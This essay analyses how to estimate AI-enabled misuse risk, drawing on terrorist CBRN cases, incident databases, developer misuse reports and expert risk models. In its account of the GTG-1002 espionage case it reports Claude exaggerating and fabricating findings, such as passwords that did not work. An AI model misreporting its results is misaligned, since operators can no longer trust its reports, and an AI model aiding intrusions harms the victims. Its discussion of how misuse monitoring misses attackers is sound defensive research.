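Aum had plenty of money and was willing to kill. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, held about two dozen properties in Japan and bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. Its violence escalated gradually. Members secretly disposed of the body of a follower who had drowned by accident, then killed his friend for trying to leave, then murdered a lawyer and his wife and baby. After the cult won very few votes in the 1990 parliamentary elections, Asahara ordered his followers to produce botulinum toxin, and in 1992 they turned to anthrax.

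The cult also had scientists, but their training didn't fit the biological work well. The man in charge of it had studied veterinary medicine and then viruses, and had little practical experience with bacteria. Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Analysts call this hands-on skill tacit knowledge, because people learn it by doing the work and can't easily write it down. Aum's expertise was better suited to the chemical work. Its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and, according to biographical notes published by FAS, reportedly joined because the cult's laboratories were better than his university's.

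Members of the Aum cult sprayed what they believed to be botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, and nobody noticed. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. He adds that even with one, the cult would probably have failed to grow it, infected its own members, or made few other people ill with its crude equipment. If he is right, one missing piece of knowledge, from an AI model or anyone else, would not have been enough for the programme to succeed.

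Aum partly succeeded with chemical weapons, though it killed few people for a group that wanted to bring on the end of the world. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Members also killed a man in Osaka with another nerve agent, VX, in December 1994. But most of the cult's attempts to assassinate individuals with chemical weapons failed, and it tried without success to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers.

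Bad management also held the cult back. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. In 1990 police arrested three of them for an unrelated land fraud, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities. The biological work didn't resume until 1992. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

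The police had many warning signs before the subway attack. In 1993 neighbours of a cult building complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance raining down, and officers took samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack. In April 1994 lawyers for the cult's victims told the police in Kanagawa that Asahara was talking about sarin in his sermons. After the attack in Matsumoto two months later, investigators first suspected a resident who had called for help. A chronology from a 1995 US Senate staff report, hosted by FAS, lists further signs, including a break-in by cult members at the Tokyo police department to steal driving licence data.

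The police misjudged Aum Shinrikyo's intent above all. They were dealing with a religious group that bought land and quarrelled with its neighbours, and they don't seem to have asked what it wanted the chemicals for. The second edition of the CNAS study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), warns that judging the cult's intentions and abilities at the time would have been far harder than judging them afterwards.

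After 1995, senior American officials and political scientists wrongly predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, as *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts. They had seen that a group could want such an attack and assumed that others would soon have the skill to carry one out.

### A food poisoning, a trusted scientist and a hidden programme

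In September and October 1984, at least 751 people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, came down with salmonella, though nobody died. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune nearby, had contaminated the salad bars of ten restaurants. They wanted to keep other residents from voting in a county election that November, and the poisonings were a trial for a larger attack that they never carried out.

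Health officials considered sabotage but rejected it because nobody had claimed responsibility and they could see no motive. They blamed restaurant workers' poor hygiene instead. A year later, Rajneesh publicly accused his own lieutenants of a series of crimes, and investigators found a matching strain in the commune's medical laboratory. As with Aum, the officials misjudged intent. The attack needed very little skill, so they had no reason to misjudge that.

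The anthrax letters of 2001 required a great deal of skill and resources. Somebody posted dried anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The letters imitated the language of Islamist terrorists, and early suspicion fell on al-Qaeda and Iraq. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) later spent years investigating an American scientist, whom the government eventually cleared and paid a settlement. The FBI closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

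If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker had spent his career working with anthrax in a government laboratory and helped investigators examine the letters. His employers and the investigators did not doubt his skill or means, but they misjudged his intent because they trusted him. He also seems to have wanted fewer deaths than he could have caused, since some letters named anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin.

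Outsiders mainly misjudged the Soviet Union's means, though those who took its signature on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons at face value also misjudged its intent. After signing, it expanded its programme, largely behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments suspected cheating but had little idea how much. When anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some leading American scientists found that plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. They described a network of sites employing tens of thousands of people.

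Defectors can also mislead. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American government relied on an Iraqi engineer in Germany who falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Satellites and inspectors can check some claims about buildings and equipment, but when a secret programme looks like a vaccine industry, outsiders depend on whoever chooses to talk.

Three of these four cases came to light through luck or a change of heart. Aum's biological attacks became known because police caught the cult for a chemical attack, the Oregon poisoning because a guru fell out with his staff, and the Soviet programme because insiders left. Other cases may still be unknown, and failures are the most likely to stay hidden.

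### What the event databases count

Researchers can use lists of events to avoid relying on a few famous cases. The best-known lists come from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) at the University of Maryland. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* recorded 517 ideologically motivated events from 1990 to 2016, from vague early plans to attacks. START built it because most older databases had treated every source as equally reliable and made little effort to check whether events had happened.

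*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes an updated version of the dataset that runs to 2024 and holds 593 events, 284 of which were attacks or attempted attacks. About 84 per cent of these attacks involved chemical agents, and about 10 per cent (28) involved biological agents. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack has used a toxin, a poison made by an organism, rather than a living germ. Over 35 years, the attacks are known to have killed 546 people and injured at least 5,845.

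A few groups account for much of the total, with the three main surges coming from Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. At least 43 per cent of attacks took place in or near an active insurgency. Fighters there have more money and more freedom to operate than a terrorist cell in a European city, so a base rate that combines the two doesn't fit either.

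The event database leaves out crimes with no ideological motive, which START has begun to collect separately. That list has only 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, but they caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Twelve of the individuals in START's files killed five or more people each, 203 in total. All twelve had a criminal motive, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. The main database also omits four of the five attempts since 2012 to poison an American president with toxins, because the culprits were plainly criminals. The Oregon poisonings are missing because the database starts in 1990.

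START uses only public sources. The United States accounts for 21 per cent of the events and about 35 per cent of the individuals, and Binder suspects that this largely reflects how much American courts publish. The Chinese government attributed 22 of the country's 24 events to a single group in 1998. Reports can surface years late, so counts for recent years may rise. But events have been declining since about 2000, which is too long for late reports to explain.

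The biggest gap concerns skill. START has a separate file of 541 people who used or tried to use these weapons, but it lacks the education of 393 of them. Of the other 148, 54 had some postgraduate training. The share with such training could therefore be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of the 393 had it, to 83 per cent, if all of them did. Binder nevertheless concludes that these attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. The education figures are too incomplete to confirm this, but he may well be right, since newspapers tend to mention it when a poisoner has a doctorate, which makes it less likely that the people with unknown education had one.

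### Many who cannot, or few who would

Even a complete list of successful attacks wouldn't be enough to work out both how many people are willing to attack and how able they are. Many willing people with little ability could produce the same small number of successes as a few who are fairly able. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different explanations predict the same data, so collecting more of the same data doesn't help tell them apart.

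Suppose that 1,000 people each try some attack once a year with a 0.00001 chance of success. On average, they would succeed once a century between them. A single person who tries once a year with a 0.01 chance would succeed just as often. If AI raised everyone's chance to 0.1, the 1,000 people would average 100 successes a year, and the single person one a decade.

We can tell these two worlds apart by counting failed attempts, because the first has about a thousand every year and the second has one. It is harder to rule out a third world, where one person tries with a 0.01 chance of success and 999 others want to try but don't because they think they would fail.

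| | Attempts a year now | Successes a year now | Successes a year if everyone's chance became 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 people try, almost hopelessly | 1,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| One person tries, nobody else wants to | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| One person tries, 999 others hold back | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

An analyst cannot tell the last two rows apart by counting attacks, whether successful or failed. To do so, they need information about people who have not yet acted.

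START's figures make the first row look unlikely for biological weapons. They include 28 biological attacks and attempts, fewer than one a year, and about 100 other plots that never reached the point of an attack. The public record has certainly missed some attempts, since one that makes no one ill, such as spraying a harmless liquid from a truck, can go unnoticed. But a thousand attempts a year is hard to believe, because the record would have to have missed nearly all of them.

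Abandoned plots are the closest the record comes to evidence about people who hold back. START knows of 32, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. An Islamic State cell in Sydney in 2017 gave up a chemical plot, tried to put a bomb on an airliner, then returned to the chemical plan before the police stopped it. These people clearly meant to kill. Binder thinks a significant number of successful bombers may have first considered a chemical or biological attack, which would put them among the 999.

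### What fifty empty years can rule out

There are no successful attacks of the worst kinds to count, but a statistical rule called the rule of three gives an upper bound on their yearly rate. If successes happen independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for r gives an upper bound of about 3/n. With no successes in 50 years, the bound is about 0.06 a year.

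At a rate of 0.06 a year, there would be an event about every 17 years on average, and the chance of 50 years without one would be one in twenty. A higher rate would make such a record even less likely. The rule doesn't show that the rate is 0.06, and a rate of zero also fits the record. Nor is the rule very reassuring, because if the event would kill a million people, a rate of 0.06 means 60,000 expected deaths a year.

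The same calculation applies to START's finding that no recorded biological attack since 2011 has used a living germ. The data run to June 2024, a period of about twelve and a half years, which gives an upper bound of 0.24 attacks a year, or roughly one every four years. The data cover only ideologically motivated attacks that somebody noticed and reported. If half of ideologically motivated attacks go unnoticed, the bound doubles.

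The assumption of independent events is also doubtful, because one group, Aum, made repeated attempts before the police dismantled it. If most of the danger comes from rare groups like Aum, 50 years may contain only one or two chances for a catastrophe, however many smaller plots there were. The CNAS study compared dealing with such cults to Russian roulette: "Many chambers in the gun prove to be harmless ..." (quoted in CNAS, 2011).

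The bound covers only the rate during those 50 years, so it doesn't hold once conditions change. It also doesn't show which factor kept the rate low. If new models multiplied everyone's chance of success by ten, a rate of up to 0.6 a year would be compatible with the same history. An analyst could instead count only the years since capable models became available. If there have been two such years, with no attack, the upper bound is 1.5 a year, so it excludes almost none of the rates people were worried about.

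### Was it skill, or something else?

One reading of the record is that lack of skill has held attacks back. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, asks why the cult failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff, and Bleek attributes much of the failure to a lack of tacit knowledge. The anthrax letters fit this reading if the FBI identified the right man, since one trained person with access did what Aum couldn't do with millions of dollars. Binder's observation that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and confined to criminal insiders also fits. If this reading is right, some people want to carry out attacks but lack the means, and a model that supplied real skill would be dangerous.

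The other explanation is that people have lacked interest, organisation or patience. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme, and many more have trained in microbiology since, yet hardly any are known to have attacked anyone with what they learned. Al-Qaeda dropped its chemical and biological efforts after repeated failures and went back to bombs and hijacking, which it knew how to do. Recorded events fell over the decades when the internet made far more technical information available. If lack of information had been the main obstacle, we would expect them to have risen. But the police also became more watchful after 2001, and reading about a technique doesn't give anyone the practical skill to use it.

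Both sides can cite Aum as evidence. Bleek thinks Aum struggled as much because of its own mistakes as because the task was hard, and that a later group might make fewer mistakes. The abandoned plots are also ambiguous, because a plotter who switches to a bomb may have found the chemistry too hard or may have preferred a quicker weapon.

The restraint of trained scientists is probably the best evidence for the second reading, but it is weaker evidence about everybody else than it seems. Suppose that 100,000 people had the skill for some attack over 25 years and one of them used it. That is one attack for every 2.5 million person-years. If a model gave the same skill to 10 million equally restrained people, there would be four attacks a year. They might also be less restrained than the scientists, who have careers to lose and colleagues who may notice if something is wrong, and whose years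 of training filter out angry people who could never have finished a doctorate.

The record suggests that the mix of obstacles varies with the weapon. Skill can't have been the main obstacle to crude poisonings, because the Rajneeshees and the criminals START documented carried them out with little of it. No one outside a state is known to have combined the skill, organisation and intent for a biological attack meant to kill thousands, so we can't tell from the record which of the three matters most for such an attack.

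AI could also add significant risk if patience is what people lack, because it could shorten the work. Suppose 100 people start a six-month project and half of those remaining give up each month. One or two would finish. If a model cut the work to three months, 12 or 13 would finish, even though nobody had become more patient. The faster cell culture in the Active Site trial makes it plausible that models could save some time, at least on single tasks. Speed would make no difference to people who never wanted such a weapon. START's databases are not based on interviews, so to find out how many plotters gave up because the work was slow, researchers would have to ask them, as Danzig's team asked Aum's leaders.

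## What developers see when deployed models are misused

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch some attackers while they are still preparing, including ones who fail. Few such failures reach a court or a newspaper. One case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) involved a group in northern Yemen that used the company's model, Claude, to write guidance software for a rocket. A test firing apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why.

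### From requests to people

The host of a model can see what users ask and what the model answers. When the model works as an agent, the host can also see the commands it runs and the tools it uses. Automatic classifiers flag suspicious activity, and investigators examine some of it and look for accounts that seem connected. For example, Anthropic attributed 16 accounts to two linked units that it associates with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies.

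Users also reveal who they are. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as computing undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. In another case, a user mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state. Anthropic states its confidence in some of these conclusions. It had medium confidence that a government contractor ran one surveillance operation, and high confidence that two groups of accounts in that operation belonged to the same actor.

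Investigators used to judge attackers partly by how sophisticated their operations were. Anthropic now considers this unreliable, because a model can build the tools and do the difficult work for someone who couldn't do so alone.

Intent is harder to infer than skill. A user who breaks into a real organisation's network and demands money leaves little doubt about their intent, but a biologist may ask the same questions whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic published five biology cases that worried it, all involving working scientists, and did not claim that any of them meant harm. Some scientists may not know what their work is for, as happened in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It adds that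 openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, so investigators who rely on users' stated aims will mostly find the careless ones.

A company that hosts a model usually can't see what happens to the work after it leaves its servers. With covert political campaigns, Anthropic often sees the planning and writing but has to rely on outside research to learn whether anyone read the result. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a telephone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, which then ran it on local models. Anthropic's ban ended the engineering help but had no effect on the finished system.

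### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published analysis of such data comes from Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify what the users did. The researchers sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts:

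| Part | Points | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, intelligence about the user, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model could help with the requested harm, and how much the interface lets users automate |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Most risk formulas, including those FAS and SaferAI use, multiply their terms. Guru and colleagues added theirs so that an account would still stand out if one part was missing or unclear. Their example is an inexperienced user who produces a working attack tool by accident. With invented scores of 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 25 for impact, that user would get 55, above the average of 46.8 for the real accounts. Multiplying the scores would give zero. Adding the terms makes the score useful for deciding which accounts to investigate,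 but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't estimate the chance of an attack.

They found that technical skill hardly separated high-risk from low-risk users. The skill grade had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. Leaving skill out of the score barely changed the ranking. The number of methods a user tried was an equally poor guide to risk. The clearest mark of a high-risk account was use of the model inside a network the user had already entered. The 54 accounts that used it to move from one machine to another in a victim's network scored an average of 56.4. However, the scoring gives such activities the most weight, which may explain part of this difference.

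The skill finding has a serious weakness because Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and tool use. It might have overrated novices whose tools it had written and underrated experts who typed short, lazy prompts. Guru and colleagues don't report checking these grades against human judgement. Errors in the grades would also make the correlation look weaker than it is. If only half the variation in the grades reflected real skill, a measured correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of about 0.4.

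The sample may also understate the importance of skill, because the most skilled attackers are probably the least likely to be among the accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. The study has no comparison group from before these models existed, so it can't show that skill matters less than it used to. Its results support only the narrower claim that, among the accounts Anthropic caught, a model's estimate of a user's skill was only weakly related to how worrying the rest of the activity was. That is still useful to investigators who would otherwise concentrate on users who seem expert.

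The share of banned accounts rated at least medium risk rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers are using AI in more dangerous ways, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could explain the whole rise if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones, even with no change in what users were doing. They also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rise in this share doesn't show that.

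### The GTG-1002 espionage case

The only account the study mentions as reaching the maximum score of 100 belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese state-sponsored, and SecureWorld's news article *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic made this attribution with "high confidence". Anthropic detected the group's cyber espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

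According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

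Outside security researchers questioned whether the model had worked as independently as Anthropic estimated. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which only it could see. The researchers also complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or traces of malicious files, that other defenders could have used to look for the same attackers. Anthropic also didn't publish its evidence for blaming China.

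Anthropic's 2026 report is easier to check. It gives technical indicators for several cases, and one case, a Russian espionage campaign, involved a method that Microsoft had already described. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian operations, led Anthropic to another case. Outsiders still can't check the conclusions that Anthropic draws from private conversations, but a social media user quoted in The National (2026) went too far in dismissing the report as more claims that "cannot be verified".

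Even if the 80 to 90 per cent figure is right, it doesn't measure uplift. If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations, assuming their time was the only limit. Checking Claude's false claims used up some of that time. A state-backed group might also have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that less experienced groups might soon be able to run attacks on this scale, but this case couldn't confirm that because the group was professional and well resourced.

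### New attackers or faster ones

Later cases come closer to showing it. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and other organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. Anthropic says that a state espionage operator, a scattered set of criminals and this hacktivist all ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic's earlier report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), mentions a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

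These cases suggest that some individuals can now do the work of a team. They don't show how often this happens, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says that they aren't typical. It is also hard to tell what these people could have done without a model. One of the two Chinese undergraduates, for example, had already interned at a security company, and the groups that used Claude to develop weapons software already had the hardware and the expertise. Anthropic also says that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique, and that what had changed was the cost of the labour.

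Google reaches a similar conclusion from broader evidence. Besides misuse of its own model, Gemini, it draws on activity in criminal forums and on investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant, which works for the victims of attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, describes attackers' growing use of agents. According to the summary in Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026), one campaign could steal thousands of login details in six hours, but people were still involved and attackers were still testing many of the techniques. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, emphasised the reach that weaker attackers gain.

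In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a new edition describing software that finds and exploits flaws with no human involved. But Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes the group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale". The groups named in the two editions include state-backed hackers from China, Iran and North Korea, who were active long before these models existed.

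OpenAI's recent reports deal mainly with covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) exposed a Russian campaign built around a supposed expert community in Israel. The Russian campaign seems to have reached few people.

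In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a bigger case. People in Russia had used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. OpenAI placed the campaign in the second-highest of six impact categories, the first it had ever put there, because the campaign seemed to have prompted comments from politicians in several countries. A separate Iranian operation got nearly 100 articles by invented journalists into real publications. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that OpenAI did not reveal how many accounts were involved or who was ultimately behind them.

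The Russian operators also asked ChatGPT to find events they had played no part in but could take credit for. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that internal reports used misleading calculations to inflate the campaigns' success. Even an operation's private documents may therefore mislead investigators, because staff may exaggerate their success to their bosses, as Aum's leaders exaggerated their progress to Asahara.

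The reports mostly show familiar kinds of actor, such as states, criminals, political activists and firms that sell influence, working faster and with fewer people. For risk estimates, this is stronger evidence of more attempts per actor, and perhaps a better chance of success, than of more actors. There is little evidence of large numbers of new attackers, but the reports would miss newcomers who work quietly or use models that nobody monitors.

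### From banned accounts to the number of attackers

Suppose a company bans D malicious accounts and its detection rate, the share of all malicious accounts that it finds, is p. The total number of malicious accounts is then D/p, but nobody outside the company knows p, and the company may not know it either.

The count also has to be adjusted for mistaken bans and people with several accounts. The table uses the 832 accounts as if they were a company's complete list. The last column is calculated as if a fifth of the bans were mistaken and each attacker had two accounts.

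| Assumed detection rate | Malicious accounts, if every ban was right | Attackers, with mistaken bans and double accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 per cent | 1,664 | 666 |
| 10 per cent | 8,320 | 3,328 |
| 1 per cent | 83,200 | 33,280 |

The same list of bans could come from fewer than 700 attackers or more than 30,000. The assumption of two accounts each is also a guess. Anthropic found one company using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and one account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news article from November, reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for this kind of copying. These figures count accounts, so they don't show how many people are involved.

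Developers probably also detect some types of attacker more often than others, which makes those they catch an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 100 skilled and 1,000 unskilled people misuse a model, and the developer catches 10 per cent of the skilled and 50 per cent of the unskilled. Skilled attackers would make up about 9 per cent of all attackers but only about 2 per cent of those caught.

Companies could try to measure their detection rate, for example by having testers act like attackers on ordinary accounts and counting how many the company catches. Kaur proposes a similar check for a search, which is to test it on a model with a known capability. The measured detection rate would hold only for attackers who behave like the testers.

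Another way to estimate the number of malicious accounts is to compare the company's bans with a list compiled independently by victims and outside researchers. If the outsiders identify 50 malicious accounts, and the company had already banned 20 of them, its detection rate is about 40 per cent, and 832 bans would imply about 2,080 malicious accounts. But outsiders tend to notice the most conspicuous operations, which the company is also most likely to catch, so the true detection rate is probably lower and the true total higher.

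Neither method would find people who use open-weight models on their own computers. According to ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news article on Google's September report, a Chinese espionage group ran open models on its victims' cloud systems, where no model company was monitoring them. Google learned of this by watching the attackers, because monitoring Gemini couldn't have revealed it. Stolen access also hides who is using a model. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month through other customers' access, so the activity appeared to come from those customers.

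Users' stated intent can make them seem less dangerous or more dangerous than they are. The GTG-1002 operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, while a novelist or a bored teenager may claim to be planning a crime they don't intend to commit.

People who try to misuse a model and give up are the hardest to count. Someone who asks one dangerous question, gets a refusal and never returns may have been only curious, lost interest, or found help elsewhere. Some might try again when a more capable or less guarded model appears.

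### Learning more about the actors

Incident reporting would help connect what model companies and victims know. A company may know that a user planned an attack but not whether it worked, and victims who know about the damage can't tell whether the attacker used AI. If both reported to the same body, analysts could begin to estimate success rates. Google can already do some of this internally because it owns the incident response firm Mandiant. But the reports would contain confidential details about victims, many of whom would worry about lawsuits or their reputation. Attacks that nobody notices would still go unreported.

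Model companies can expose operations that use several models by sharing what they find. In one fraud, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude, posing as invented people, talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Other companies' models produced the pictures and suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps look genuine. Each company could see only its own part until Anthropic shared what it had found. Governments can add what their intelligence services know about a group, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they have passed findings to authorities.

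Monitoring for misuse is a considerable intrusion on privacy, because most of the people a classifier flags may be innocent. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of malicious users and 0.1 per cent of the rest. Among a million users, it would flag 90 malicious ones and about 1,000 others. Investigators would have to read some of those people's conversations to work out which users were malicious. If companies shared the flags before anyone had checked them, an innocent user could lose access to several services at once.

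Companies also can't investigate records they haven't kept. Some business customers have agreements that the model company will retain none of their data, but Anthropic argues that some retention is necessary to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. Retention again puts mainly ordinary users at risk, because their private conversations could be leaked or demanded by governments.

Identity checks would make it easier to tell how many people are behind a set of accounts. Anthropic already has a verification programme for security professionals whose work resembles an attacker's, and releasing a capability only to verified users would extend this approach. But some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. Anthropic's report describes state agencies tracking dissidents abroad, and a leaked file of names and conversations could put those dissidents in danger. Checks also fail when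 attackers use stolen identities or a real customer's access. And a scientist at a state laboratory could pass a check honestly without the company learning anything about the purpose of the research.

Following up on banned users gives some of the best evidence of persistence, which is part of intent. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of an operator who was giving virologists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days, and Anthropic kept watching and learned that one worrying project had gone beyond the funding proposal that first drew its attention.

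Following up on banned users requires a company to keep data on people who are no longer customers, including those it banned by mistake. It also detects persistence much better than giving up. If a company bans 100 people and sees 30 of them return, it knows that at least 30 were determined. The other 70 may have given up, come back unnoticed, moved to another company or downloaded an open-weight model. Other companies could help find some of those who moved, but not those who now run a model at home.

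## Expert panels and numerical risk models

Analysts who can't count attackers can ask experts to estimate how many there are, then combine the answers with estimates of what those attackers could achieve. SaferAI attempted this for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), which models nine scenarios, from amateurs' fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states.

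### One human panel and many simulated experts

For each scenario, the researchers first used past cases and figures from police forces and security companies to estimate what the four factors in the expected-harm formula would be without AI. Then they had to estimate how each factor would change as models improved, and no data existed for that.

Researchers asked experts to use two benchmarks to relate a model's abilities to the risk of cyberattacks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. An expert might have to estimate how many criminal groups would attempt an attack if a model could solve one task, then do the same for four other tasks of different difficulty. Analysts can use the answers to estimate the risk from a model that doesn't exist yet.

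The human panel covered only one scenario, in which organised criminals use ransomware against small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after learning what the others think. Because the chance of success was split into steps, the scenario had ten factors, and each expert was asked for up to 50 estimates per round.

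That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers used simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and asked it for estimates from each point of view. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each repetition picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and calculates the yearly damage. All the values come from the same expert because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. If the simulation mixed experts freely, high and low answers would tend to cancel out, and the total would look more certain than it should.

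With the best models of October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. This count is weak evidence of how often AI helps attackers in general, because the researchers had left out scenarios in which they expected it to make no difference. The largest increase was in the amateurs' email fraud, but that result is poorly supported because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

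Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues found a second cause. Some of the original ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of very high values, and the simulated experts had replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average. Suppose an attack usually costs its victim $1 million but has a 5 per cent chance of costing $100 million. The average is about $6 million. An expert who gives a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million leaves the usual cost unchanged but cuts the average to $1 million.

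The results showed no consistent pattern by attackers' skill, and no single factor accounted for most of the change across the scenarios. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. According to the simulated experts' answers, a shortage of equipment and the risk of attracting the police would limit this number. But misuse reports AI companies have since published suggest that models are increasing it, which is a good reason to ask human experts about this factor again.

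### Why wide disagreement need not produce one dominant factor

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities (how many actors, how many attempts, how much damage) than about chances of success. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about chances stayed about the same. The simulated experts' estimates of chances were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower.

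Murray and colleagues calculated how much the distribution of total damage would change if analysts knew one factor exactly. All four factors mattered to a similar degree, so no single one, including the number of actors, accounted for most of the uncertainty about total damage.

Part of the explanation may be that a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of actors has no such limit. Estimates of 0.01 and 0.1 for a probability are only 0.09 apart, while estimates of 100 and 1,000 for the number of groups are 900 apart, yet either disagreement changes the product tenfold. Disagreement about the chance of success can also build up over several steps. If one expert gives each of eight steps a 0.7 chance of success and another gives each a 0.9 chance, their overall estimates are 0.06 and 0.43, a sevenfold difference.

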